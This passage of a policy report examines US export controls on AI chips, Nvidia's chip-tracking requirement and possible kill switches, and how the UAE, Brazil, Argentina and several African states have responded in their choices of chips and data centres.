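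*Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), the text of the rule, links the change directly to Iran. It cites decades of joint work against Iran and its allies, and the UAE's "key role" in Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 American military campaign against Iran. Freifeld of Reuters made the same connection in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (2026). The rule also eases exports of military goods. TNW cites a Wall Street Journal report that Sheikh Tahnoon approached the White House directly after the war began.

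The war had also put the data centres in danger. Iran's Revolutionary Guards repeatedly targeted Emirati sites developed with American companies, according to Hussain in the South China Morning Post. Chips and military protection had therefore become parts of the same relationship for the UAE. Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, judged that the return for the United States was unclear. The rule itself contains no new Emirati commitment on chips.

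The rule weakens the legal basis for a duty to track chips, though it neither creates nor repeals one. BIS attached its 2025 security and reporting terms to export approvals, so those terms don't cover shipments that need no licence. They probably still apply to chips that arrived under the old approvals. For later shipments, monitoring depends on the agreement between the governments and on G42's own promises. G42 responded to the rule by promising to maintain "rigorous safeguards". Talal Al Kaissi, who runs Core42, argued that the change would strengthen AI security (Combs, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*, 2026).

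The law firm Covington's summary, *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026), explains that the exemptions leave in place the existing restrictions on Chinese companies and on military uses. The November rule on remote access covers data centres everywhere, so G42 also needs to know who its large customers are.

### A permission that expires

The US exemptions for G42 and Core42 end automatically on 6 April 2027, 270 days after they began, unless the companies have become American by then. The UAE government's exemption has no such end date. Companies that had not become American could apply to stay on the list, and the commerce secretary would have to decide within 30 days. The exemptions cover shipments and transfers, so GPUs already installed would keep running if the exemptions ended.

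G42 executives have held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, according to a Bloomberg report cited by TNW. G42 declined to comment, and no decision has been made. A later administration could change the list again, so TNW overstates the case when it argues that American ownership would turn a temporary licence into a property right.

American ownership could also give Washington more power over Emirati computing than tracking does. Even without a kill switch in the chips, the US government could order an American parent company to stop serving a customer, much as its June order led Anthropic to withdraw two models. The UAE could protect its most sensitive systems by running them on government-owned GPUs, which its agencies can import without a licence.

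A sale might exempt G42 from Nvidia's new tracking requirement. G42 probably counts as a "non-US Neocloud" today, but if the sale made it an American company, it could fall outside that term even though it would still run the same chips in the same buildings.

### What Gulf officials and executives have said

Emirati officials have presented monitoring as a point of pride. In *Ambassador Al Otaiba Delivers Remarks at SCSP AI+ Expo* (2026), the ambassador praised the RTE as a gold standard with "active oversight by both governments". He was just as direct about dependence: "We are not hedging. We are not diversifying away." Some enthusiasm was to be expected, since the audience was in Washington and the UAE wanted more chips, but an ambassador's public statement commits the government more firmly than a company's press release does.

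Company executives have used similar language. Al Kaissi said trust and verification must be "engineered directly into the compute layer", meaning the computing equipment itself. Peng Xiao, G42's chief executive, said the company had spent over two years establishing itself as a reliable partner for American firms.

Al Otaiba and G42 discussed monitoring at length in these statements but did not mention disabling chips remotely, so their support for monitoring is not evidence that the UAE would accept a kill switch.

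Qatar, Bahrain and the UAE signed a statement at the June 2026 summit of Pax Silica, the US-led supply-chain group. In November, Qatar and the UAE also joined the San Francisco Declaration. Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact* (2026) describes the declaration as a "common understanding" of sensitive technologies and the need to safeguard them, with five proposed working groups. Joining shows that Qatar wants to align with the United States, but the declaration's terms are too broad to establish Qatar's view of chip tracking.

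Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive amid what Al-Monitor's *What does Nvidia CEO's resignation mean for the Middle East's AI buildout?* (2026) called an "explosive espionage scandal". The two countries signed the declaration three days later, so trouble at their main supplier evidently did not stop them from moving closer to Washington.

Analysts largely agreed about the effects. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told Hancock that the Gulf's deals with Nvidia rest on agreements between governments and would survive, though Huang's departure could slow them. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment expected Nvidia to honour its contracts but focus more on compliance and on checking how customers use chips. Nvidia announced its tracking requirement twelve days later, which fits his forecast. Essaid was more hopeful, suggesting in an Abu Dhabi newspaper article, *Trump's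 threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* (2026), that the uncertainty could give regional technology companies an advantage.

### How the Gulf hedges

Al Otaiba's claim that the UAE is not hedging is accurate for the chips in G42's data centres, but less accurate for the Gulf's technology as a whole.

G42 and Humain both buy from several American chipmakers. While its Nvidia licences were held up in 2025, G42 built relationships with AMD, Cerebras and Qualcomm, and became Cerebras's largest customer. Humain has a joint venture with AMD and the network equipment maker Cisco, which will begin with a 100-megawatt data centre, according to The American Bazaar. TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin's Humain flexes its AI muscle* reports that Humain already runs sites with Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm technology. As with India's purchases, buying from several suppliers reduces the risk from problems at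 Nvidia but offers little protection against the US government.

The UAE also invests in the companies it depends on. G42 holds a stake in Cerebras, and the Abu Dhabi fund Mubadala backs GlobalFoundries, which makes chips for the American military. An investor may be listened to in Washington and receive a share of the profits, but it cannot overrule BIS. G42 had to wait for licences even though Microsoft and the American private equity firm Silver Lake were already among its shareholders.

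Chinese technology remains common outside the most advanced data centres. According to The Week's *How the Gulf has emerged the newest battleground in global AI race* (2026), Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent have built data centres or supplied telecoms networks and other systems across Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Qatar and Bahrain, and much of it is still running. The article also describes the appeal of cheap, capable Chinese open-weight models. An Abu Dhabi university and G42 built their K2 Think model, released in 2025, on Alibaba's open Qwen model and ran it on Cerebras chips. The developer of an open-weight model cannot switch off a copy that runs on Emirati machines.

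Huawei has also tried to sell AI chips in the region. Bloomberg reported in July 2025 that the company had approached potential customers in the UAE and Saudi Arabia about its older Ascend 910B chip, in quantities in the low thousands, but had not yet closed a deal. The report does not show whether it closed one later. But G42 was already limiting itself to Western hardware, and Humain ruled out Huawei three months later, so the two largest potential customers were unavailable to Huawei.

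Washington had also made such a purchase risky. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that "using Huawei Ascend chips anywhere in the world violates U.S. export controls" (Fortune, 2025). It soon softened this to a warning about the risks of using the chips, but a company waiting for an Nvidia licence still had good reason to take the warning seriously.

### Trust or a lack of alternatives

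The Gulf governments may have made concessions because they trust Washington. The UAE has some reason to, since it already relies on American weapons and works with the United States on nuclear energy under strict safeguards. A government that flies American fighter jets has long accepted that a foreign supplier controls its spare parts and updates, so depending on American chips may seem similar.

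The lack of another supplier explains more of the evidence. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year and would sell most or all of them in China. Even that total would have been only two fifths of the 500,000 Nvidia chips a year that the UAE was negotiating for. Bloomberg's *MBS's Pivot to AI Hinges on Trump Deal to Import US Chips* (2025) likewise describes Humain's plans as dependent on American chips.

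The timing and extent of the concessions also fit this explanation. G42 and Humain gave up Huawei while they were seeking American technology, and G42 offered its monitoring system before the first chips of the new deal arrived. Gulf states have kept much of their Chinese technology outside the projects that need advanced American chips. If trust were the main reason for the concessions, Gulf states would have less need to keep using Chinese clouds and networks.

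Soliman argues in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (2026) that clear security standards can themselves give emerging markets a reason to choose American technology over Chinese. The Gulf deals show that strict terms do not necessarily drive buyers away. They are weaker evidence that buyers like the terms, because G42 and Humain had no comparable offer without them. The deals also do not show what either company would do with a free choice, since buying from Huawei could have lost it access to Nvidia.

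G42's behaviour after April 2027 would be a better test. The case for trust will be much stronger if G42 keeps its monitoring system after gaining lasting access to American chips. If it lets the system lapse, it probably made the offer only to get the chips.

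## Latin America

In August 2026 Brazil announced that it would build one AI supercomputer with Huawei and buy another through a tender that officials expect Nvidia to win. Brazilian buyers needed no American licence for advanced chips at the time, so the government could have used American hardware for both. It explained in a statement quoted by CDO Magazine that "the strategy is not to depend on a single company, technology or country."

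This is the best evidence from the region because it is an official statement backed by spending. But depending on a single supplier carries several risks, including high prices, shortages and orders from Washington. The statement therefore shows that concern about sovereignty shaped the purchase, but not that officials had chip tracking or kill switches in mind.

### What Brazil means by digital sovereignty

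*Soberania Digital no Brasil* (Miguel, Valadares and colleagues, 2026), a discussion paper by science ministry officials, treats digital sovereignty as a country's capacity for self-determination in the digital sphere. It lists Brazil's dependence on foreign cloud services and AI systems as a weakness, along with gaps in semiconductors. The national AI plan (PBIA in Portuguese) provides 23 billion reais (about $4.4 billion) for 2024 to 2028, according to Lusa's *Brazil* (2026).

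In the government's own cloud, sovereignty mainly means that Brazilians run it. In a presentation, Roncaratti (2025), a digital government official, described a sovereign cloud as one with operational autonomy and a lower risk of control by outside actors. Two state companies, Serpro and Dataprev, provide the service, and Serpro's *Nuvem Soberana* describes its management as "100% national". But Serpro expanded the cloud by buying equipment from large technology companies that already supplied its public cloud services. Capital Digital's *Soberania digital*, published in November 2026, lists Amazon, Google, Oracle, Microsoft and Huawei among the companies that federal services still rely on.

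Local management lowers the risk that a foreign company will lock a ministry out of its systems, as Microsoft locked out Nayara Energy in India. It offers less protection against losing updates and spare parts, which still come from abroad.

Brazil has also used tax breaks to attract data centres. Under Redata, a temporary measure that needed approval from Congress to stay in force, companies paid no import duty on data-centre equipment that had no Brazilian equivalent if they reserved at least 10 per cent of their capacity for the Brazilian market, according to Particle.news' *Lula Signs Redata, a Tax-Incentive Regime to Attract Data Centers to Brazil*. Since Brazil makes no advanced AI chips, the measure in effect made foreign GPUs cheaper. The Rio Times' *Brazil Is 42nd in Digital Maturity* reports that domestic production meets about 8 per cent of Brazil's demand for chips of all kinds,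 and that the country's most advanced manufacturing dates from the early 2000s. Brazil is in the early stages of a partnership with Spain to develop semiconductors based on RISC-V, an open chip design standard.

### Sanctions, tariffs and the GPS scare

In July 2025 President Trump announced a 50 per cent tariff on Brazilian goods, citing the prosecution of former president Jair Bolsonaro. Later that month the US Treasury sanctioned Alexandre de Moraes, the Supreme Court judge in charge of the case. The sanctions barred American companies from doing business with him until the Treasury lifted them in December.

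Some Brazilians feared that Washington would next withdraw GPS, the American satellite navigation system. RNT Foundation's *Could U.S. sanctions impact Brazil's GPS?* (2025) passed on an article from the Brazilian site Mix Vale and warned that such worries could push countries towards BeiDou, the Chinese equivalent. The foundation, an American group, campaigns for alternatives to GPS, so it had an interest in taking the fear seriously.

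The United States would find it very hard to cut off GPS for Brazil alone. Each satellite broadcasts the same signal to more than a third of the Earth's surface. If the United States switched satellites off as they passed over Brazil, it would also cut off Brazil's neighbours and aircraft over the Atlantic. It could jam the signal in a limited area, but only with transmitters within range. Most modern phones can also use European, Russian and Chinese satellites.

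An AI chip that needed an operating licence would be much easier to cut off selectively than GPS. The issuer could refuse to renew the licences for one laboratory's chips in Rio de Janeiro while every other chip on the continent kept working. The GPS scare had a weak technical basis, but the same fear would be far more reasonable if chips with expiring licences were sold.

The dispute led Brazilian officials to reconsider what the state buys. In September 2025 the government was considering a price preference for non-American goods in public purchasing, according to Prensa Latina's *Brazil considers imposing restrictions on U.S. goods purchases* (2025). This was a milder alternative to a ban. In January 2026 the physicist Anderson Gomes, who directs a Brazilian centre for strategic studies, argued for a national positioning system in a newspaper article, *Rumo a um "GPS brasileiro"* (Gomes,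 2026), and wrote that Brazil should not rely exclusively on foreign systems for sensitive functions.

Other preparations may have had nothing to do with Washington. *Brazilian Plan for the Implementation of a Minimum Operational Network (MON)* (2025), a paper that Brazil submitted to ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, describes how aircraft would navigate if satellite signals failed. Brazil presented the plan as following ICAO's recommendations, and jamming and technical faults are reason enough to have one.

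Relations worsened again in July 2026, when the United States imposed new tariffs. The foreign minister, Mauro Vieira, said Washington was bothered by Brazil's refusal to bow to its "unreasonable demands" in negotiations (Correio Braziliense (2026)). Brazil announced the two supercomputers five weeks later.

### From one supercomputer to two

In April 2025, before the sanctions, the Brazilian government planned to spend 1.8 billion reais on a single AI supercomputer. The science minister, Luciana Santos, later said the government had rewritten the plan so that it could buy one American machine and one Chinese one, according to The Brazilian Report's *Brazil to order two supercomputers, one from each superpower*. The timing suggests that the dispute with Washington influenced the change but does not prove it, because President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva had long argued for strategic autonomy.

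| System | Hardware | Cost | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Santos Dumont, the existing state-run supercomputer | 248 Nvidia H100 GPUs in its largest section, with Intel and AMD processors | Not comparable; built in stages since 2015 | In use |
| Tendered machine, Rio Grande do Norte | Open to any supplier; officials expect Nvidia | 959 million reais ($185 million) | Tender suspended on 29 October |
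| Huawei and iFlytek project, Rio de Janeiro state | Huawei is the partner; reports do not name the chip | 1.3 billion reais ($251 million) | Due to start in July 2027 |

The Santos Dumont figures come from a report carried by BeBeez. The Chinese project is the larger of the new ones, with about 57 per cent of the money. Brazil's national education and research network will carry it out, and the partners intend to develop Portuguese-language AI models (Forum Macao's *Brazil announces partnership with Chinese companies to develop artificial intelligence* (2026)).

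Two common reasons for choosing Huawei, Chinese loans and speed, do not explain Brazil's choice. Ayres of Reuters reports that a Brazilian science fund will pay for both projects. The government also hoped to have the tendered machine running by the end of 2027, only months after work with Huawei was due to begin. Price is harder to rule out without knowing how many chips Huawei will supply. Help with Portuguese-language models may also have mattered.

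The Next Web's *Brazil is building two AI supercomputers, one Chinese and one American* (2026) points out that Brazil will need two sets of software and two groups of trained engineers, and will be unable to pool the machines. A government that accepts these drawbacks probably cares about not depending on a single supplier. Lula made a similar point when the tender opened: "Neither the Chinese nor the Americans are better than us" (El Destape's *Brasil lanza una licitación millonaria para construir una de las diez supercomputadoras* (2026)).

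### What the tender asks of a supplier

The conditions for the second machine are in the *Termo de Referência* (2026) from FACC, the foundation handling the purchase for the National Laboratory for Scientific Computing (LNCC). The document lists reducing structural dependence on foreign computing infrastructure as one of the purchase's aims.

The most relevant condition requires the supplier to grant a "perpetual and irrevocable" licence for the embedded software that the system needs to run, including the software that controls and manages its GPUs. A chip that needed new permission every month to keep working would be unlikely to meet that condition. Bidders must also disclose any restrictions on the licence and explain how these fit the goal of national technological autonomy. Tracking software that cannot stop a chip might meet the licence condition, but a bidder would have to consider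 whether to list it as a restriction.

Under a perpetual licence, Brazil could sue for breach of contract if a supplier disabled the machine, but damages would not restart it. The licence also could not force an American company to send updates that the US government had forbidden.

Other conditions are meant to make it easier to switch suppliers. A bid fails unless users can export every AI model trained on the machine in an open format and run it elsewhere. FACC's reason is that public bodies and the armed forces may run a national language model on different equipment. Bidders can earn extra points for sharing the designs of at least two earlier generations of servers, so that Brazilian engineers can learn to fit accelerators from different manufacturers.

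Even so, the software list shows how hard it is to avoid Nvidia. It allows other companies' tools and any accelerator that can do the work, but many of its examples are Nvidia products, including the CUDA programming toolkit and TensorRT-LLM, which runs language models. A competitor would have to prove that its alternatives work at least as well.

The machine may also be smaller than the publicity implies. Brazil wants it to rank among the world's ten most powerful for AI, but the site allows only 3 megawatts for computing, storage and networking. That would power fewer than 1,000 GPUs at the 3.1 kilowatts per GPU implied by Humain's plans in Saudi Arabia. The $185 million price would buy about 1,200 chips at the roughly $150,000 each implied by Yotta's order in India, and fewer after paying for storage and five years of support.

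### Delays and a new licence requirement

The supercomputer purchase has been postponed. Queiroz (2026) reported in *Compra de supercomputador é adiada e pode avançar durante transição de governo* that FACC had changed the tender's scoring, giving 20 per cent of the marks to production in Brazil and cutting the weight of price from 30 to 10 per cent. Assembling servers locally would bring work to Brazilian factories, but foreign companies would still design and control the accelerators.

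FACC then suspended the process on 29 October to revise the specifications. Bidders will have 35 working days after FACC publishes the new version, which pushes the choice of supplier into 2027, according to *Supercomputador de R$ 1 bilhão da IA brasileira pode ficar para 2027* (Queiroz, 2026). Delivery could take another 520 days. Until then, the winner must offer remote access to at least 5 per cent of the promised capacity, but the documents do not clearly require those computers to be in Brazil, so Brazilian researchers could depend on a foreign cloud.

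The US position changed while the tender was stalled. In August, The Next Web noted that Brazil had not said whether US export rules would apply to the Nvidia machine. Under BIS's November rule, they clearly do. Because the LNCC is a Brazilian public body, Nvidia or its reseller would need a licence, and BIS could make reporting or location checks a condition of that licence. US officials might also ask what separates the machine from the Huawei project, since the same national programme pays for both.

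The first real test of the two-supplier policy may therefore be BIS's decision on the licence. If BIS refuses it or attaches terms that Brazil rejects, the Huawei machine will look like a sensible precaution. If BIS approves it on mild terms, Brazil will have kept both options with some paperwork.

The policy also depends on who governs Brazil. Flávio Bolsonaro, the former president's son, promised closer ties with Trump and went into October's run-off as the favourite, according to The Brazilian Report's *Brazil's AI supercomputer tender, decoded* (2026). He did not say in his programme what he would do about the purchase. The armed forces have their own reasons to continue the policy. A defence ministry order of August 2026 calls for domestic AI capabilities and less dependence on foreign suppliers, though it sets no budget (Queiroz (2026), in *Defesa cria IA militar e busca recursos em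 fundo bilionário da Ciência*).

### Huawei's cloud and the Ascend reports

Huawei was already an established cloud provider in the region. In November 2025 Huawei Cloud said it had data centres in five Latin American countries and would expand in Chile and Brazil. Its Brazilian operation has three linked sites, according to AI Magazine (2025), and Huawei Cloud began selling AI services in Brazil that month. Peter Zhou, who runs the cloud business, said in March 2026 that it would expand AI computing in Brazil and Mexico (Prensa Latina, *Huawei boosts leadership in cloud services for Latin America*, 2026).

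PulseAugur's *Huawei eyes Latin America for Ascend AI chip deployment*, a summary of a South China Morning Post story from June 2026, says that Huawei is "exploring" putting its Ascend AI chips into these data centres. It gives no number of chips, and Mark Chen, the president of Huawei Cloud in Latin America, offered no launch date. Reports in 2026 that Huawei is already putting the chips there overstate this evidence. The Brazilian supercomputer is a firmer commitment, and Ascend is the most likely chip for it.

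A customer who rents Ascend chips from Huawei would escape American location checks, but Huawei could close the account as easily as an American cloud provider could. The supercomputer in Rio might give Brazil more independence than the cloud service if Brazilian staff run it and can maintain it without Huawei's help.

### Chile, Mexico and Argentina

According to Huawei Cloud, Chilean companies chose its service for practical reasons, including reliability during power cuts, fast connections, round-the-clock support and the ability to keep their data in Chile. The last reason is a kind of sovereignty concern, though it is about where files are stored and who may read them. Huawei selected these satisfied customers, and they speak for their businesses, not for the Chilean state.

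Mexico has a stronger commercial reason to stay close to Washington. Its factories assemble many of the AI servers that American data centres use, so a dispute over export rules could threaten jobs as well as the supply of chips. In November 2025 the government announced a public supercomputer, Coatlicue, at a cost of about 6 billion pesos. Huawei hopes to make sales in Mexico and Colombia, but this is weak evidence of what either government fears.

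Argentina contrasts most sharply with Brazil. President Javier Milei has made alignment with the United States central to his foreign policy, and in a joint trade statement of November 2025 the two governments agreed to look for ways to align their export controls. That wording is too general to show that Argentina would accept chip tracking, but it suggests a willingness to cooperate.

Argentina's best-known AI project is a planned data centre in Patagonia that could cost up to $25 billion. OpenAI and the energy company Sur Energy signed a letter of intent for it in October 2025, and Milei's government welcomed it as foreign investment. Brazil plans to spend public money on machines that its own institutions will run. The Patagonian project, if it goes ahead, would provide far more computing power than those machines, but its main customer would be an American company. Argentina would gain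 construction work and tax revenue, but little say over who could use the chips or when they might be switched off.

One advantage of Argentina's position is that its companies can still import advanced AI chips without a country-wide licence requirement, while their Brazilian competitors have needed a licence since November.

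## Africa

Buyers in most African countries need no country-wide American licence to import advanced AI chips, but they have bought very few. Cassava Technologies, a telecoms and data-centre company, runs the continent's best-known AI installation in Cape Town, with 2,000 GPUs. A single Indian company, Yotta, plans to buy nearly fifty times as many. For most African governments, the first problem is getting computing power at all, and they very rarely comment publicly on who might track the chips or switch them off.

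### How little computing power there is

Africa has nearly 18 per cent of the world's people and 0.6 per cent of its data-centre capacity, according to World Bank figures cited in *Vodafone, Cassava and Elsewedy sign $1bn deal for Egypt AI data centre* (Williams, 2026). An industry association counts 360 megawatts (MW) of capacity in operation, 238 MW under construction and 656 MW planned. The campus planned in Abu Dhabi would have almost fourteen times Africa's current capacity. Techeconomy, a Nigerian news site, reports a forecast that African capacity will triple to about 1.2 gigawatts by 2030, which would only keep pace with growth elsewhere.

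Most of that capacity serves ordinary computing. Only about 5 per cent of African data centres are ready for AI hardware, which needs far more power and cooling. *Infrastructure fundamental for Africa to realise AI ambitions* (Tredger, 2026) quotes Boyd Chislett, a Cassava executive, as saying the continent would need over 100 MW "just to handle 40 000 GPUs". At that rate, Africa's data centres together could power about 144,000 GPUs if they did nothing else. By comparison, the UAE's preliminary agreement with Washington allows for up to 500,000 chips a year.

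The world's 24 poorest economies, most of them African, hold less than 0.1 per cent of global computing capacity, according to the World Bank report covered in Axios' *Poorest countries aren't set up to benefit from AI productivity* (2026). A kill switch would not directly affect a government that has no AI chips, although its officials may rely on AI services hosted abroad.

### What governments have said

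In their main AI documents, African governments ask for computing power and control over data. Rwanda's 2023 AI policy includes computing capacity among its priorities. The 55-member African Union (AU) adopted a continental AI strategy in July 2024, and Nigeria published a draft national strategy a month later. Egypt and Kenya followed in early 2025 with strategies that treat infrastructure and data as foundations. All of these documents predate the Chip Security Act, so the absence of objections to it does not amount to a position on tracking.

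South Africa has debated data more than hardware. In a 2021 draft policy, its communications department proposed treating data generated in the country as national property, but it adopted a milder data and cloud policy in 2024. *AI's uncertain opportunity for Africa* (Adegoke, 2026) describes the absence of African languages from large language models as a major concern for the continent's policymakers.

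No African government is known to have published a view on the Chip Security Act, Fleet Intelligence or remote disablement. Officials' actions since tracking became an issue suggest that they have other priorities. In September 2026, Egypt's communications ministry was preparing an agreement with Nvidia to cooperate on computing and skills, according to Whitehead (2026), *Egypt and NVIDIA Prepare AI Cooperation MoU Covering Compute, Skills and Startups*. Morocco's digital ministry signed a memorandum with Vertiv, an American maker of power and cooling equipment, for a 50 MW "sovereign" data centre (Kerboute (2026), *Le Maroc s’allie à Vertiv pour un data center souverain*).

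"Sovereign" in these projects mostly means that data stays in the country. A Vodafone Egypt executive, quoted in Cassava Technologies' *Launch of Egypt’s First National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Factory*, described the service as using "locally hosted global technologies that ensure data residency within Egypt". Keeping data in Egypt makes it easier to apply Egyptian law to it, but does not guarantee that the computers will keep running if a foreign supplier withdraws support.

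The closest thing to an African Union (AU) comment on chip controls came from Marie-Antoinette Rose Quatre, who heads the African Peer Review Mechanism, an AU body that assesses how member states are governed. "We are failing to get the fundamentals right," she told a conference in Cape Town in November 2026, pointing out that 57 per cent of African schools have no computers. She was talking about development in general, but her remark helps to explain why chip controls get so little official attention.

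### Cassava and its Nvidia chips

Cassava, founded by the Zimbabwean billionaire Strive Masiyiwa, has its headquarters in London and most of its business in Africa. It became Nvidia's first cloud partner on the continent. Masiyiwa said he had personally secured the GPUs in talks with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, according to MEA Tech Watch's *Cassava Technologies Unveils Major AI Factory Plans with 12,000 Nvidia GPUs*. A competitor or a ministry would find it hard to copy a supply arrangement that depends on Masiyiwa's access to Huang.

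Cassava's plans are much larger than what it has installed. Intelligent CIO Africa's *NVIDIA and Cassava Technologies launch US $ 700m AI data centre rollout* described 3,000 GPUs for South Africa, followed by 12,000 more in Egypt, Nigeria, Kenya and Morocco. The later *Masiyiwa's Cassava taps Silicon Valley's Graphiant to secure African networks* (2026) gives 12,000 GPUs for all five countries at a cost of $720 million. Williams notes that Cassava had promised its South African capacity for June 2025 but began installing it only in March 2026.

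A lack of demand does not seem to be holding Cassava back. Its Cape Town site is already full, and it is trying to raise up to $1 billion from investors in the United States and the Middle East, mostly to buy Nvidia chips, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *Cassava reportedly seeks up to $1bn for Nvidia chips for African AI* (Popa, 2026). That $1 billion would buy fewer than 7,000 of Nvidia's newest GPUs at the roughly $150,000 per chip implied by Yotta's order.

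Cassava will operate a data centre in Egypt. Vodafone will provide the cloud service and customers, and the Egyptian company Elsewedy Electric will build the centre and supply its power. It would start at 20 MW, about 5.6 per cent of Africa's current total data-centre capacity, and could grow to 200 MW. The partners signed an agreement in September 2026 but had announced no construction milestones two months later. Egypt's power shortages could delay the project.

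### Morocco, Gulf money and Huawei

Morocco has the most ambitious project, the Nexus AI Factory near Casablanca, which has an initial budget of $1.2 billion and a target of 500 MW, using Nvidia's Blackwell chips. According to *Nvidia confirme deux grands projets d'intelligence artificielle au Maroc* (2026), two ministries and the national investment agency are involved, and Nvidia is supplying technology but not money. allAfrica's *Le Maroc, futur leader continental africain des data centers et de l'IA* (2026) calculates that 500 MW would exceed the present capacity of Africa's five leading countries combined. The work under way is far smaller. FiveNines Group, which has joined Nexus, is in the early design phase of a 20 MW data centre near Casablanca (Daoudi, *FiveNines Group Leads Development of 20MW AI Data Center Near Casablanca*, 2026).

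Gulf investors are involved in several of these plans. The mobile operator MTN has formed a data-centre venture with a UAE-based investor, and an Abu Dhabi energy company owns most of TAQA Morocco, which will supply the Nexus site with renewable power. In 2024 Microsoft and G42 announced a $1 billion package for Kenya built around a geothermal-powered data centre. Popa suggests that Gulf investors may see Africa as a way to spread their risk after the war with Iran endangered data centres in the Gulf.

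Gulf investment could also bring American monitoring to Africa. If G42 owned chips in Kenya and included them in the monitoring system it has offered to Washington, American officials might know more than Kenyan regulators about how the chips were used. G42 has not said whether the system would cover sites outside the UAE.

Huawei has run a cloud region (a group of linked data centres) in South Africa since 2019 and in Egypt since 2024. It has also equipped government data centres, including one that Senegal built at Diamniadio with a Chinese loan and opened in 2021. President Macky Sall, seeking independence from foreign hosts, ordered the state's data moved there from servers abroad. These projects are mainly for storage and ordinary computing, and there is little public evidence of large installations of Huawei's Ascend AI chips in Africa.

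| Project | Chip supplier | Scale | Funding | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cassava, Cape Town | Nvidia | 2,000 GPUs, fully used | Cassava, which is seeking American and Middle Eastern investors | Cassava |
| Vodafone, Cassava and Elsewedy, Egypt | Nvidia | 20 MW at first; 200 MW intended | About $1 billion; shares not published | Cassava |
| Nexus AI Factory, Morocco | Nvidia | 500 MW target | $1.2 billion at first; no direct investment by Nvidia | Nexus Core Systems, with South Korea's Naver Cloud in the consortium |
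| MTN venture, South Africa and Nigeria | Not named | Planned | MTN and a UAE-based investor | The venture |
| Microsoft and G42, Kenya | Not named | Announced in 2024 | $1 billion package led by G42 | G42 to build; Microsoft to run its cloud there |
| Huawei Cloud, South Africa and Egypt | Huawei | AI chips not disclosed | Huawei | Huawei |
| Diamniadio, Senegal | Huawei equipment; no AI chips reported | National data centre | Chinese loan | Senegalese state |

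Only at Diamniadio does an African state run the computers itself.

### How tracking would reach a ministry that rents

Nvidia has not said whether its tracking requirement for foreign neoclouds covers Cassava. Cassava might argue that it isn't a neocloud, since it also has 116,000 km of fibre and renting out GPUs is only part of its business. But Nvidia counts Cassava among its "AI Clouds", and the company has its headquarters outside the United States. In Southeast Asia, Nvidia reportedly makes partner status conditional on monitoring. If it extended that condition to Cassava, the company would find it very hard to refuse.

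Suppose an Egyptian ministry rents GPUs from Vodafone for a health service. Cassava runs the servers and would have to install Nvidia's software on them. The ministry has no contract with Nvidia, so it would have no direct way to object and might never learn that the software was there.

Nvidia could also learn the ministry's name from the customer lists it reportedly asks neoclouds for. Cassava might list only Vodafone, or it might have to list the ministry too. A health ministry may not mind being listed, but an intelligence service planning a large AI project probably would. German companies that rent from neoclouds face a similar problem, and *Nvidia will KI-Cloud-Anbieter außerhalb der USA zur Standortprüfung seiner Chips verpflichten* (Seyfferth, 2026) advises them on what to clarify.

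Faisal, citing The Information, writes that Nvidia can also take chips back if the data centre meant to house them falls behind schedule. This condition could matter more to African cloud providers than tracking. Cassava's first site was about nine months late, and power supply could delay the Egyptian one. A company in Cairo or Lagos could therefore lose its chips because a substation was late, even if it had not broken any export rule.

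Even a rough location estimate can show that a chip in Cape Town is not in China. Nvidia also plans on-site inspections, according to *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (Udinmwen, 2026).

Egypt has long been in one of the groups of countries that need an American licence for advanced chips. The Egyptian data centre will therefore probably need a licence that a similar one in Kenya or Morocco would not, and BIS could attach reporting conditions to that licence.

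The rule on remote access could also affect African customers. Zimbabwe has long been on the US arms embargo list, so companies based there are among the restricted customers. If the GPUs at Cassava's Cape Town site were H100s, Cassava would need a licence before renting about 760 of them, or 38 per cent of the site, to such companies. Small users are far below that limit. Under a programme announced by the Rockefeller Foundation (2025), Cassava is to give computing time to charities working in eight countries, including Zimbabwe.

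### Renting and owning

A ministry that rents computing power can start with a few GPUs, needs no power station or specialist engineers, and can leave when the contract ends. But its provider can lock it out, as Microsoft did to Nayara Energy in India. A Liberian charity that uses Cassava's computers depends on that foreign company and on South Africa's power grid, as well as on Nvidia.

A ministry that owned its GPUs would avoid the risk of a lockout and would probably also avoid Nvidia's condition for neoclouds. Cassava's plan works out at about $60,000 per GPU, including the surrounding infrastructure. At that price, a server with eight GPUs would cost nearly $500,000. Many finance ministries could afford one, and it would be enough to run an open-weight model on confidential records, though the ministry would still need staff to maintain it. Owning a few machines for the most sensitive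 work and renting the rest may suit more African states than building a national AI data centre.

### Old dependence or no computing power

The Ethiopian-born researcher Abeba Birhane argued in a 2020 essay, *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa*, that imported AI weakens local products and leaves the continent dependent on Western software and infrastructure. The essay was about technology companies in general and appeared years before the present dispute over chips. Its argument would apply closely to a remote kill switch, which would let a foreign company or government stop equipment that Africans had paid for.

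American commentary gives this worry some support. An article from the Carnegie Endowment urges the US government to promote American cloud services in countries such as Kenya and Nigeria, partly because rented computing power "can be limited or restricted as needed". The article is advice and does not describe US policy, but it shows that some people in Washington see the ability to cut off customers as an advantage.

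In the best-known African case of suspected spying through foreign hardware, Le Monde reported in 2018 that computers at the African Union's headquarters in Addis Ababa, which China had built and equipped, had been sending data to Shanghai every night for five years. China denied it, African Union (AU) officials publicly played it down, and the AU signed a new cooperation agreement with Huawei the following year. The AU's response suggests that even a serious suspicion about foreign hardware may not outweigh the need for it. The report concerned spying rather than disablement, and no government or company is known to have remotely disabled AI chips in Africa.

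Others argue that the continent needs foreign hardware too much to turn it away. Chislett said that achieving "AI sovereignty" meant going back to the question of infrastructure. He sells computing power, so he has an interest in this view, but the capacity figures support his claim of a shortage. The African Development Bank also warned that Africa was gaining little from the global boom in AI investment (Whitehead, 2026, *Africa Is Missing Out on the Global AI Investment Boom, AfDB Warns*).

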